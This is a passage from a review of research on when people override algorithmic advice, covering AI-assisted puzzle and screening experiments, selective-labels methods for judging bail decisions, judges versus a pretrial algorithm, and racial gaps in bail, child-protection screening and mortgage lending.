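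One group of 108 participants had to submit the algorithm's predictions unchanged, while a second group of 184 could adjust them. The second group adjusted 63 percent of the predictions. They adjusted 60 percent of the least accurate quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64 percent of the rest. They also made smaller changes to the least accurate predictions. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the first group.

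Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed as an "emergency brake", but participants saw the same facts as the model. The largest errors probably involved teenagers whose results were surprising given those facts, so participants could not have identified them from the profiles. By contrast, Allegheny's screeners could hear the allegation and Credit2B's suppliers knew their customers, which gave both groups information their models lacked. The experiment is better evidence that people need extra information to correct a model than that they are bad at using such information.

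In other experiments, people could have found the right answer with more thought. The preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

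In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles for which they never consulted it. Access also made them more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. The override rates below cover only puzzles for which people consulted the chatbot:

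| Experiment | Right answers overridden | Wrong answers overridden |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7% | 20% |
| Second, no time limit | 20% | 25% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 28% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 12% | 20% |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 8% | 42% |

People in the first experiment followed 80 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, but much of this was probably not deference, because the chatbot gave the wrong answers that people tend to reach by themselves. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, and people consulted it on 53 percent of the puzzles where it was available. If the whole loss came from those consultations, people gave about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations. In most of the other cases where people followed the chatbot, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

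With 30 seconds per puzzle, people were no more likely to reject the chatbot's wrong answers than its right ones. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They overrode twice as many wrong answers as the other participants, but they also solved more puzzles without the chatbot (64 percent compared with 42 percent). Relative to those scores, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 19 points and the other participants' by 12, so there is no sign that it did them less harm.

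### Two scores for the same applicant

College admissions decisions have no known correct answers, so researchers cannot plant advice that is simply wrong, but they can test whether decisions depend on arbitrary differences in a score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this on 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university. They trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications. The models were about equally accurate, but their scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, differed for 73 percent of applicants. The researchers randomly chose which model's score admissions officers would see for each application. This avoided deliberately giving anyone a score from a worse model.

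Among applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4 percent of those whose higher score was displayed and 4.0 percent of those whose lower score was displayed. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.21), so officers seem to have kept most of the arbitrary variation in scores from affecting admissions. But the margin of error allows an effect of about one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter.

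Lee and colleagues also checked whether larger gaps between the scores had larger effects, but their breakdown appears to reverse the sign for applicants whom the first model scored higher. With the signs corrected, displaying the higher score raised admissions by about 2.4 points when the gap was three and lowered them by about 4.3 points when it was five, though the second figure is based on only about a dozen admissions. A consistent effect of the score would not produce this pattern, but the results are too erratic to rule out that it influenced some people.

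The experiment doesn't show whether the officers gave the score little weight or used it but treated small differences as unimportant. High-scoring applicants did get in far more often, but the models had learned from the university's past decisions, so this would have happened even if no officer had looked at the scores. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and a direct recommendation to admit or reject might have had more effect.

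### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

Wrong advice matters less if people gain more from right advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

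| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI help than without it, but the better of the two alone would usually have outperformed the combination. When people alone were more accurate than the AI alone, the combination outperformed both on average. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the advice.

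They illustrate this with two tasks from the same earlier study, in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time. People identified 81 percent of birds correctly alone and 90 percent with the AI. They spotted 55 percent of fake hotel reviews alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was less than the AI alone. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, either the person or the AI would have been right about 95 percent of the birds and 88 percent of the reviews. People using the AI came close to that limit with birds but fell far short with reviews, where they apparently couldn't tell which answer to trust.

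Adding explanations or confidence levels to the AI's output made no clear difference. On tasks that involved creating content, such as text or images, people working with AI did slightly better on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, but this gain could be due to chance. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. The AI systems are also old by now. If newer ones outperform people at more tasks, the finding for stronger AI becomes more relevant, but people may also interact with them differently.

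### Outside the laboratory

These experiments usually plant errors much more often than a tool that a hospital would buy would make them. The suggestions were wrong in 30 percent of Dratsch and colleagues' main set and about half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Frequent mistakes can make people wary, so users of a more reliable tool might follow its rare mistakes even more readily. Those mistakes would still do less total harm because there would be fewer.

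The stakes were also low, as Sele and Chugunova's participants could earn at most 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction. A doctor who could miss a cancer has more reason to check the advice, but also more reason to fear blame for rejecting advice that turns out to be right. Participants also worked without colleagues who might notice a mistake or defendants who could appeal. Colleagues or appeals could stop some wrong decisions from taking effect, unless the people reviewing those decisions trust the same advice.

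Experiments with medical professionals have also found that wrong advice makes people less accurate. Besides the studies of mammograms and brain scans, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, cites an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. It also cites one in which an AI assistant made pathologists more accurate overall but misled them on hard cases. In both the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, wrong advice affected experienced participants less, though few experts took part.

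The evidence from other professions is more limited. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found that wrong advice affected judgments about defendants, but their participants were not judges. Shaw and Nave's result on rewards and feedback comes from people recruited online to solve puzzles. That result would be hard to reproduce in court, where judges get feedback late or not at all.

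## Whether overrides improve accuracy when outcomes are missing

Shaw and Nave knew the answer to every puzzle they set, but court records don't show how defendants jailed until trial would have behaved if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this gap in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). As with loans, researchers can see what happened after a lenient override, but not what would have happened without a harsh one, such as jailing a defendant the algorithm recommended releasing.

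### A judge and an algorithm with the same release rate

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases and releases 800 defendants. The algorithm would also have released 800, but not the same ones:

| | Algorithm would release | Algorithm would detain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 700, of whom 112 offended or missed court | 100, of whom 40 offended or missed court |
| Judge detained | 100, of whom *m* would have | 100, unknown |

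Of the 800 people the judge released, 152 failed, or 19 percent. The algorithm would also have released 800 people, including 112 of those who failed. Its other failures would have come from the 100 people whom the judge jailed against its advice, and their number, *m*, is unknown. The judge chose better than the algorithm only if *m* is more than 40. The 100 people whom both would detain don't affect the comparison.

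Comparing the two at the same release rate separates skill from leniency. A judge who released only 500 people might well see fewer failures per release, but that wouldn't make her a better forecaster. It also means that the answer doesn't depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Count a release that goes wrong as a loss of 1 and a needless detention as a loss of *c*. Replacing the judge with the algorithm then changes the total loss by

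(1 + *c*) × (*m* − 40).

Each extra person counted in *m* adds one bad release to the algorithm's total and removes one needless detention from the judge's. At *m* = 40, the algorithm and the judge are equally good for any value of *c*.

### Estimating the missing number

Three common methods give different answers for this judge:

| Method | Estimate of *m* | Judge's failure rate compared with the algorithm's |
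|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 16 | 3 points higher |
| Bounds | 0 to 100 | From 5 points higher to 7.5 points lower |
| Extrapolation across judges | 20 | 2.5 points higher |

Imputation assigns detained people the failure rate of similar people who were released. Of the 700 people whom both the judge and the algorithm would release, 16 percent failed, so *m* would be 16. But the judge may have jailed some of the 100 because of a threat described in the police report, which the algorithm didn't use. Those people would then be riskier than released defendants with the same score, and imputation would leave out the information that might have justified the override.

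*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) says that to get a single answer this way, researchers must assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, release was unrelated to how they would behave, and that every kind of person had some chance of release. Researchers can't confirm the first assumption from court records. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about imputation methods in general. Stevenson and Doleac imputed outcomes when they simulated strict adherence in Virginia and, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, acknowledged the limitation.

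Another approach, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), fills in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision. This works if the experts agree because of what they know, but they may instead be making the same mistake.

Bounds avoid such assumptions by calculating the best and worst cases. If none of the 100 would have failed, the algorithm's failure rate is 14 percent, and if all of them would have, it is 26.5 percent. The judge's 19 percent lies between the two. The range widens as judges detain more people against the algorithm's advice. D'Amour explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that a randomised trial can narrow it, because decisions made with and without advice reveal different outcomes.

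Extrapolation uses the decisions of other judges. It requires a court that assigns cases almost at random. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each judge, take only the defendants whom the algorithm would release. Record what share of them the judge released, and what share of those released failed.
2. Compare the judges. Suppose those who released 80 percent of this group had a failure rate of 14.5 percent, and those who released 90 percent had a failure rate of 15.5 percent.
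3. Extend the line to a judge who releases everyone in the group and so has no missing outcomes. It reaches 16.5 percent.
4. Apply that rate to the algorithm's 800 releases, which gives 132 failures. Subtracting the known 112 leaves 20 for *m*.

The judge had 152 failures, 20 more than the algorithm would have had, or 2.5 percentage points.

This estimate assumes that the line continues in the same way beyond the most lenient judges. The researchers need to extend it only slightly if several judges release 98 percent of the group, but if no judge releases more than 80 percent, the answer depends heavily on whether they draw a straight line or a curve. Small errors also matter, because each percentage point at the end of the line changes *m* by eight people. If the line ended at 19 percent instead of 16.5, *m* would be 40 and the judge would do as well as the algorithm.

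### Starting from the most lenient judge

A fourth method, contraction, tests the algorithm only on people whose outcomes are known. Suppose a more lenient judge released 900 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 171 of the 900 failed. Researchers remove the 100 people the algorithm rates riskiest from those 900, as if it had jailed them. If 35 of those 100 had failed, then 136 of the remaining 800 failed, or 17 percent. The stricter judge in the example also released 800 people, but 19 percent of them failed.

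This calculation uses only observed outcomes. But the lenient judge had already jailed 100 people, perhaps for reasons that weren't in the algorithm's data, so the 17 percent reflects the judge's knowledge as well as the algorithm's predictions. Contraction also can't show what would happen if the algorithm released more people than the lenient judge did.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used differences in leniency between randomly assigned judges to estimate what would have happened if jailed people had been released. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried several assumptions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime.

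The stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than only the next-riskiest defendants. Judges also gave the current charge too much weight, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and treating low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, apparently because it reproduced their general habits without their inconsistencies.

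Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same cases with weaker assumptions about what judges wanted to achieve. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Decisions improved when a model replaced judges only where they made such mistakes. Whether it should replace them everywhere depended on how one weighed jail against crime.

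These judges decided without the algorithm's advice, so none of their mistakes were overrides. The studies show that an algorithm can forecast better than a judge working alone, but a judge who sees the algorithm's advice could outperform it by overriding only its mistaken recommendations.

### Sixty-two judges who could override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested that possibility in a large mid-Atlantic city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The court ran day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random.

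Each judge received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention only for defendants with the highest new-arrest score, about 16 percent of cases. The report also included facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as a description of the charge and whether the defendant was homeless. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes.

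The judges detained 12 percent of defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining. Overall, they overrode 18 percent of its recommendations. The advice did influence them somewhat, since release rates fell by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from release to detention.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, using extrapolation to estimate the missing outcomes. The judges' releases led to a new arrest or missed court date 2.4 percentage points more often than the algorithm's would have (standard error 0.5). About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 percent did better; the same figures appear in the abstract of the later journal version (2025). Sixty-nine percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing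 the same number of people at random.

Their summary figures allow a rough check. For every 1,000 defendants, the city's judges decided as follows:

| | Algorithm recommended release | Algorithm recommended detention |
|---|---|---|
| Judges released | 744, of whom about 107 failed | 84, of whom about 25 failed |
| Judges detained | 101, unknown | 71, unknown |

About 15.9 percent of the people whom judges released were arrested again or missed court. The algorithm's failure rate would have been the same if about 27 of the 101 people whom judges detained against its advice had failed in these ways after release. That share would be nearly twice the failure rate of the low-risk people whom judges did release. Angelova and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that only about 10 would have failed, with a margin of error from zero to about 23. Even the top of that range is below 27, so the conclusion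 that the average judge did worse than the algorithm doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the missing outcomes.

The comparison with random release is less reliable. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would have failed if everyone had been released. That implies that about 9 percent of the 172 people whom judges detained would have failed, well below the rate among those they released. Yet the detained people had longer criminal records, and the algorithm considered 71 of them high-risk. A more flexible curve lowers the estimate for all defendants to 13.5 percent, which implies only about 3 failures among the 172.

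Judges could conceivably be that bad at choosing whom to jail, but the curves may also be too low at the end. If detained people would have failed as often as released people with the same recommendation, about 16.7 percent of all defendants would have failed, and the average judge would have done slightly better than random. The 69 percent estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be well under half or nearly 100 percent.

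The 90 percent figure is firmer, with a standard error of 6 points. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and, beyond that, assumed the outcomes most favourable to judges, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without any extrapolation, the share could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. 95 percent of judges did worse than a machine-learning model built from the same information.

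The gaps between judges largely persisted over time, so they were not just luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose predicted failure rate was 1 point above the algorithm's in the first half was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the second.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges did not override less often than the other judges. Both groups overrode at similar scores and for people with similar recorded histories. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone who was on probation or parole than someone with the same score who was not.

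Angelova and colleagues therefore looked at how judges used information the algorithm didn't have. They trained one model to predict the better judges' decisions from the facts available to the algorithm, and another to predict the weaker judges' decisions from the same facts. The better judges did better than their model, which suggests that they noticed something useful in individual cases. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so they seem to have added mistakes when they departed from their usual decisions.

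The weaker judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct.

The weaker judges also reacted to crimes unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the weaker judges' rate about 12 points down in the second shift and recovering soon after. Across all judges, the extra detentions were mainly of people the algorithm rated low-risk, and the failure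 rate among those released hardly changed.

The two groups also set different conditions. The weaker judges were 9.9 points more likely to set money bail. The better judges were 12.8 points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol, such as treatment.

This last difference is a problem for the study because, if treatment or supervision prevents some misconduct, the better judges' lower failure rate may partly reflect the release conditions they set. Their overrides would still have helped, but through better conditions instead of better forecasts. The algorithm's estimated failure rate would also depend on the conditions set for the people it chose to release.

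Another weakness of the comparison is that its "high-skill" group may include judges who were worse than the algorithm. Individual judges' results were too noisy to identify the top 10 percent, so the researchers counted judges as highly skilled if they had less than a 90 percent chance of being worse than the algorithm. A judge with an 85 percent chance of being worse would qualify. The group averages imply that these judges handled roughly a fifth of the cases. As a group, they beat the algorithm by 1.5 points.

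Such judges would be hard to pick by their backgrounds. Experience, party and a law degree didn't predict skill. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only clear result among the eight characteristics tested, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to set money bail. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching other judges to do the same and giving them regular feedback on people who fail after release. The idea is reasonable to test, but the survey is too small to show that training would work.

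### When a judge wants something else

If a judge releases a risky defendant because jail would leave three children without a carer, she may look like a poor forecaster even when she knows the risk exactly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in their city requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate also accounts for a general preference for leniency. A judge who wanted to release more people but agreed with the algorithm about who was riskiest would have the same failure rate as the algorithm.

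Judges might still care more about violent crimes than missed court dates, so the researchers repeated the analysis separately for missed dates, new arrests and violent arrests. They also weighted each failure by its estimated cost to society, and 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. To check for favouritism, they compared judges with the algorithm within groups defined by race, age, education or severity of charge. If judges did badly only because they deliberately favoured the young, for instance, they should have done as well as the algorithm when choosing among young defendants. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse.

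These replies cover many possible goals, but not reasons that the court didn't record. A judge who considers a defendant's children would still look like a bad forecaster in every test. Angelova and colleagues accept that an unrecorded goal could explain some of the gap, though such a judge would still fall short of what the law asks. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm kept its advantage after they accounted for employment and marital status, which makes family and work a less likely explanation for bail decisions generally.

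The weaker judges' reaction to unrelated crimes is hard to defend on any ground. A judge who cares about families, for example, has no reason to jail more low-risk people for a few shifts and then return to the usual rate.

The objection is much stronger outside bail. Angelova and colleagues say their method doesn't suit sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers may properly pursue several goals at once. Their method can't show whether Virginia's judges were wrong to be lenient with young offenders.

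### Managers and doctors

Employers face the same problem, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) partly avoids it by comparing managers with one another. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary of the study, managers who overrode more ended up with worse workers, though they should have ended up with better ones if their overrides drew on useful knowledge. The comparison is fair only if the managers had similar applicants, since managers with weaker applicants might also override more. Among the bail judges, by contrast, skill was unrelated to how often they overrode.

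For doctors, the missing outcome is how a patient would have fared with a different treatment. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck and colleagues, 2021) examined departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Angelova and colleagues report that measurable differences in how much patients would benefit did not justify most of these departures, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. However, a doctor may know that a patient falls often or forgets pills without writing it down, so unmeasured differences may have justified some departures. Earlier studies of drug alerts, in which experts reviewed charts, also relied on what someone had recorded.

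Medical tests also create selective labels, because a result exists only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) used machine learning to study errors in doctors' decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite the paper among works suggesting that most decision-makers might do better by strictly following an algorithm.

By contrast, Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do. Expertise may help them recognise when a guideline doesn't fit, although they might also just feel freer to ignore it.

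### Why Dane County points the other way

In the Dane County trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), Ben-Michael and colleagues concluded that the PSA alone would tend to do worse than the judge. But in the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm alone would have done better than most judges. Several differences between the studies could explain why their results differ.

The most important is how often the tool and the judge were strict. Angelova and colleagues compared them at the same release rate. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail for 344 of the 943 defendants whose recommendations the judge didn't see, and the judge set it for 238. Let *x* be the number of defendants who misbehaved after the judge gave them a signature bond against the PSA's recommendation. Let *m* be the number who would have misbehaved among those given cash bail against it. Replacing the judge with the PSA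 changes the total loss by

(1 + *c*) × (*m* − *x*) + 106*c*,

where *c* is now the cost of a needless cash bail. The last term comes from the PSA's 106 additional cash bails, and it was zero in the example with equal release rates. The PSA could therefore rank defendants better than the judge and still lose because its cut-off was too strict. This is why the Dane County result depends on the relative cost of the two mistakes.

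A closer comparison would adjust the PSA's cut-off so that it recommended cash bail about as often as the judge set it. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can evaluate such a rule with the existing data, though it would probably give a range instead of a single estimate.

The tools also differed in how well they separated high-risk from low-risk defendants. The mid-Atlantic city built its algorithm for local use, tested it on its own defendants and updated it several times. Released defendants whom it had rated high-risk were 14.8 percentage points more likely to fail than those rated low-risk. In Dane County, people whom the PSA scored as high-risk for missing court did so only a little more often than people with low scores, so judges had more room to improve on the tool.

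The Dane County judge also had more information. The judge read an officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from a defence lawyer, while the judges in the other city usually decided before hearing from anyone. The decisions differed somewhat too. A Dane County defendant could pay cash bail and go home, but Angelova and colleagues classified people as released or detained by whether they actually got out.

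Finally, the Dane County results appear to come from one judge. If one judge in ten can beat an algorithm, that judge may be one of them. This would be fairly unlikely by itself, but it becomes more plausible with a weaker tool and more information about each case.

The studies also make different comparisons. In Dane County's trial, researchers could compare the same judge's decisions with and without the PSA. Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city had the algorithm's advice in every case, so Angelova and colleagues could compare the judges' decisions only with the algorithm's own. The judges who did worse than the algorithm might have done even worse without its advice.

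## Overrides by race, age and social group

Whether overrides make decisions more equal depends on the comparison, just as it does for accuracy. When people override a tool, their decisions can be more equal than before they had it but less equal than if they had always followed it.

Suppose a court jailed 40 percent of Black defendants and 25 percent of white defendants before it had a tool, and could then adopt either of two:

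| | Black defendants jailed | White defendants jailed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges before any tool | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Tool A, followed in every case | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| Judges using tool A | 35% | 25% | 10 points |
| Tool B, followed in every case | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| Judges using tool B | 45% | 25% | 20 points |

With tool A, judges' overrides widen the gap between the two groups from 5 to 10 points, but the gap is still smaller than it was before the court adopted the tool. With tool B, overrides narrow the gap from 25 to 20 points, but it is still larger than it was before the tool. An official deciding whether to restrict overrides needs to compare the gap after overrides with the gap under the tool alone, while one deciding whether to buy the tool needs to compare it with the gap before the tool.

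A gap between two groups may be fair if they differ in risk, so researchers often compare people with the same risk score. This helps only if the score means the same thing for both groups. It may not if, for instance, police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct.

### Kentucky judges and the same recommendation

Selective adherence means following the same recommendation more often for some groups of people than for others. It is fairly easy to detect in Kentucky, where the 2011 law recommended against money bail for every low-risk and moderate-risk defendant. If judges had always followed that advice, there would have been no racial gap in money bail among these defendants.

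Albright's earlier paper on the law, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for white ones, even when their scores were identical. The racial gap grew after the law took effect. Fogliato and colleagues, who summarise the paper, attribute the growth both to judges treating Black and white defendants differently and to judges in whiter counties following the recommendations more.

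The difference between counties could widen the statewide gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Suppose the algorithm recommends against money bail for 900 white and 100 Black defendants in one county, and for 500 of each in another. Judges follow the recommendation for 60 percent of each group in the first county and 40 percent in the second. Across the two counties, 53 percent of the white defendants and 43 percent of the Black defendants avoid money bail. Persuading the second county's judges to follow the recommendation more often would close this gap, but training judges to notice their own racial bias would not.

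To detect whether a judge treats Black and white defendants differently, researchers have to compare defendants who have the same score and appear before that judge. Even then, the judge hears about the alleged crime, which the score mostly leaves out. If the charges differed between the two groups, a judge who considered only the charges could still override the score more often for one group. The selective labels problem would also make it hard to tell whether the extra overrides prevented any misconduct.

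The law made judges more lenient overall, so the gap could have grown because white defendants gained more from it, even if Black defendants were no worse off than before.

Virginia's judges likewise favoured young defendants and white defendants over others with the same risk score.

### Three studies of Allegheny County

Riley contrasts evidence that judges' overrides can disadvantage Black defendants with evidence that child protection workers' overrides may reduce racial gaps. The evidence on child protection workers comes mainly from Allegheny County's hotline.

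Three groups of researchers have studied the tool's effect on racial gaps there, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that screeners narrowed the gap that the tool alone would have produced. The same group soon reran its figures with better data from the county in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). Fogliato and colleagues found that the gap was no different from what it had been before the tool was introduced. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that the tool reduced the gap.

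The table shows how many percentage points more often the county investigated reports about Black children, leaving out reports that the law required it to investigate:

| Study | Before the tool | Screeners with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | |

The first two studies closely agree that screeners using the tool produced a much smaller gap than the tool alone would have, and about the same gap as before the county adopted it. Rittenhouse and colleagues don't estimate a gap for the tool alone. They call that comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is a good reason not to use the comparison to judge the county's decision to adopt the tool, but it is still the right one for judging the effect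 of the screeners' overrides.

### How large the tool's own gap would be

The gap for the tool alone depends on its cut-off. Stapleton and colleagues simulated a rule under which the county investigates every child the tool rates high-risk. The county would then investigate 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children, which is the 17.9-point gap in the table. It would also investigate 58 percent of all children, far more than screeners chose to investigate. If the county investigated only children whose scores were high enough for a mandatory flag, it would investigate 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

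Fogliato and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having the tool select the same number of calls for investigation as the screeners did. The tool would have selected 66 percent of calls about Black children and 51 percent of other calls, while the screeners selected 62 and 53 percent. So the screeners narrowed the gap, but by about 6 points instead of almost 11.

Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference by race in how closely screeners followed the tool's score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in their 2020 paper. At any given score, the odds of investigation were about 50 percent higher for a call involving a Black child, both before and after the tool was introduced. Because screeners also relied on other information, the large racial difference in scores carried over only partly into their decisions.

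The figures for poverty are similar. Before the tool, screeners investigated 66 percent of calls about children in poor neighbourhoods, where at least a fifth of households were below the poverty line, and 61 percent of other calls. Afterwards the rates were 58 and 57 percent. The gap narrowed from 5 percentage points to 1, although Fogliato and colleagues' regressions don't show that the tool was the reason. If screeners had followed the tool alone, they would have investigated 65 percent of calls about children in poor neighbourhoods and 54 percent of other calls.

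### Whether the tool reduced the gap

The findings of "no change" and "a reduction" are closer than they sound, because a true fall of around 2 points in the gap would fit both. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the gap fell by 3.3 points, with a margin of error from about 1.9 to 4.7. Fogliato and colleagues' simple comparison shows no fall, but if about half of their calls involved Black children, chance alone could move that result by about 2.5 points in either direction.

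The studies also cover different calls. Rittenhouse and colleagues used 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, while Fogliato and colleagues used about 23,600 from 2015 to 2017. In the first study 44 percent of reports were investigated, compared with about 60 percent in the second, so the researchers must have left out quite different cases. Such choices can greatly affect the results. When Stapleton and colleagues corrected their own data, the gap before the tool was introduced shrank from 11.3 to 7.8 points.

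Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest change among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the racial gap fell by 6.0 points from 9.2. These reports usually default to investigation unless a supervisor agrees to drop them. Fogliato and colleagues' estimates are similar in direction. After the tool was introduced, the odds of investigating a call with a flag-level score rose by an extra factor of about 4 if the call involved no Black child and about 3 if it did, though that difference could be due to chance.

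The gap seems to have narrowed at least partly because the county investigated more white children, not because it investigated fewer Black families. Before the tool was introduced, screeners dropped high-scoring reports about white children more often than equally high-scoring reports about Black children. The default made both harder to drop. Whether this counts as progress depends on how investigations affect families, since they can protect a child in danger but can also be frightening and intrusive.

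In a randomised trial in one Colorado county, by contrast, Grimon and Mills found that access to the algorithm's score reduced racial gaps among low-scoring children, though few children in the county were Black.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of the 2026 Allegheny study's three authors, built the tool under contract and still work with the county, which they disclose in the paper. The study also relies on a comparison over time, so another effort to reduce racial gaps in 2016 could have produced the same result. That explanation is less likely, but still possible, because such an effort would have had to work mainly on high-scoring reports.

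The paper's evidence on foster care addresses this problem more directly. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared reports that screeners could drop with reports that the law required the county to investigate, where the tool could not affect the decision. The racial gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points in the first group relative to the second, about half of its earlier size. Investigators never saw the scores, so the drop must have come from a change in which families they visited. But the estimate is imprecise and is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

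### Gaps that override records miss

Some defendants never receive a recommendation, so they don't appear in any override rate. Virginia's pretrial tool requires an interview in jail, and pretrial officers told Riley they suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had declined the interview, to avoid arranging it. A public defender said that courts hold a missing score against a client if a note describes the client as uncooperative.

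Officers also make choices about the answers that produce the score. Virginia's tool treats people as employed if they work at least 20 hours a week. One officer told Riley that he counted any job that filled those hours, even if the defendant paid no tax on the earnings. A stricter officer would give a defendant with untaxed casual work a higher score. A judge could then follow the resulting recommendation, and the records would show no override. Riley's interviews don't show how often this happens or which groups benefit, but it would matter most to people without formal work.

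### Mortgage lenders

Researchers can also use mortgage lending to separate the gaps between groups in a tool's recommendations from those that people add. American lenders run most applications through automated underwriting systems, which don't consider the applicant's race when they recommend whether a loan qualifies. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, compared those recommendations with lenders' final decisions.

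Black and Hispanic applicants were less likely than white applicants to get a favourable recommendation, largely because they had lower credit scores and higher debts. These differences in recorded risk explained most of the racial gap in refusals, but a small gap remained among applicants with similar recorded characteristics. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that facts missing from their data explain at least some of this remaining gap, so it probably overstates unequal treatment.

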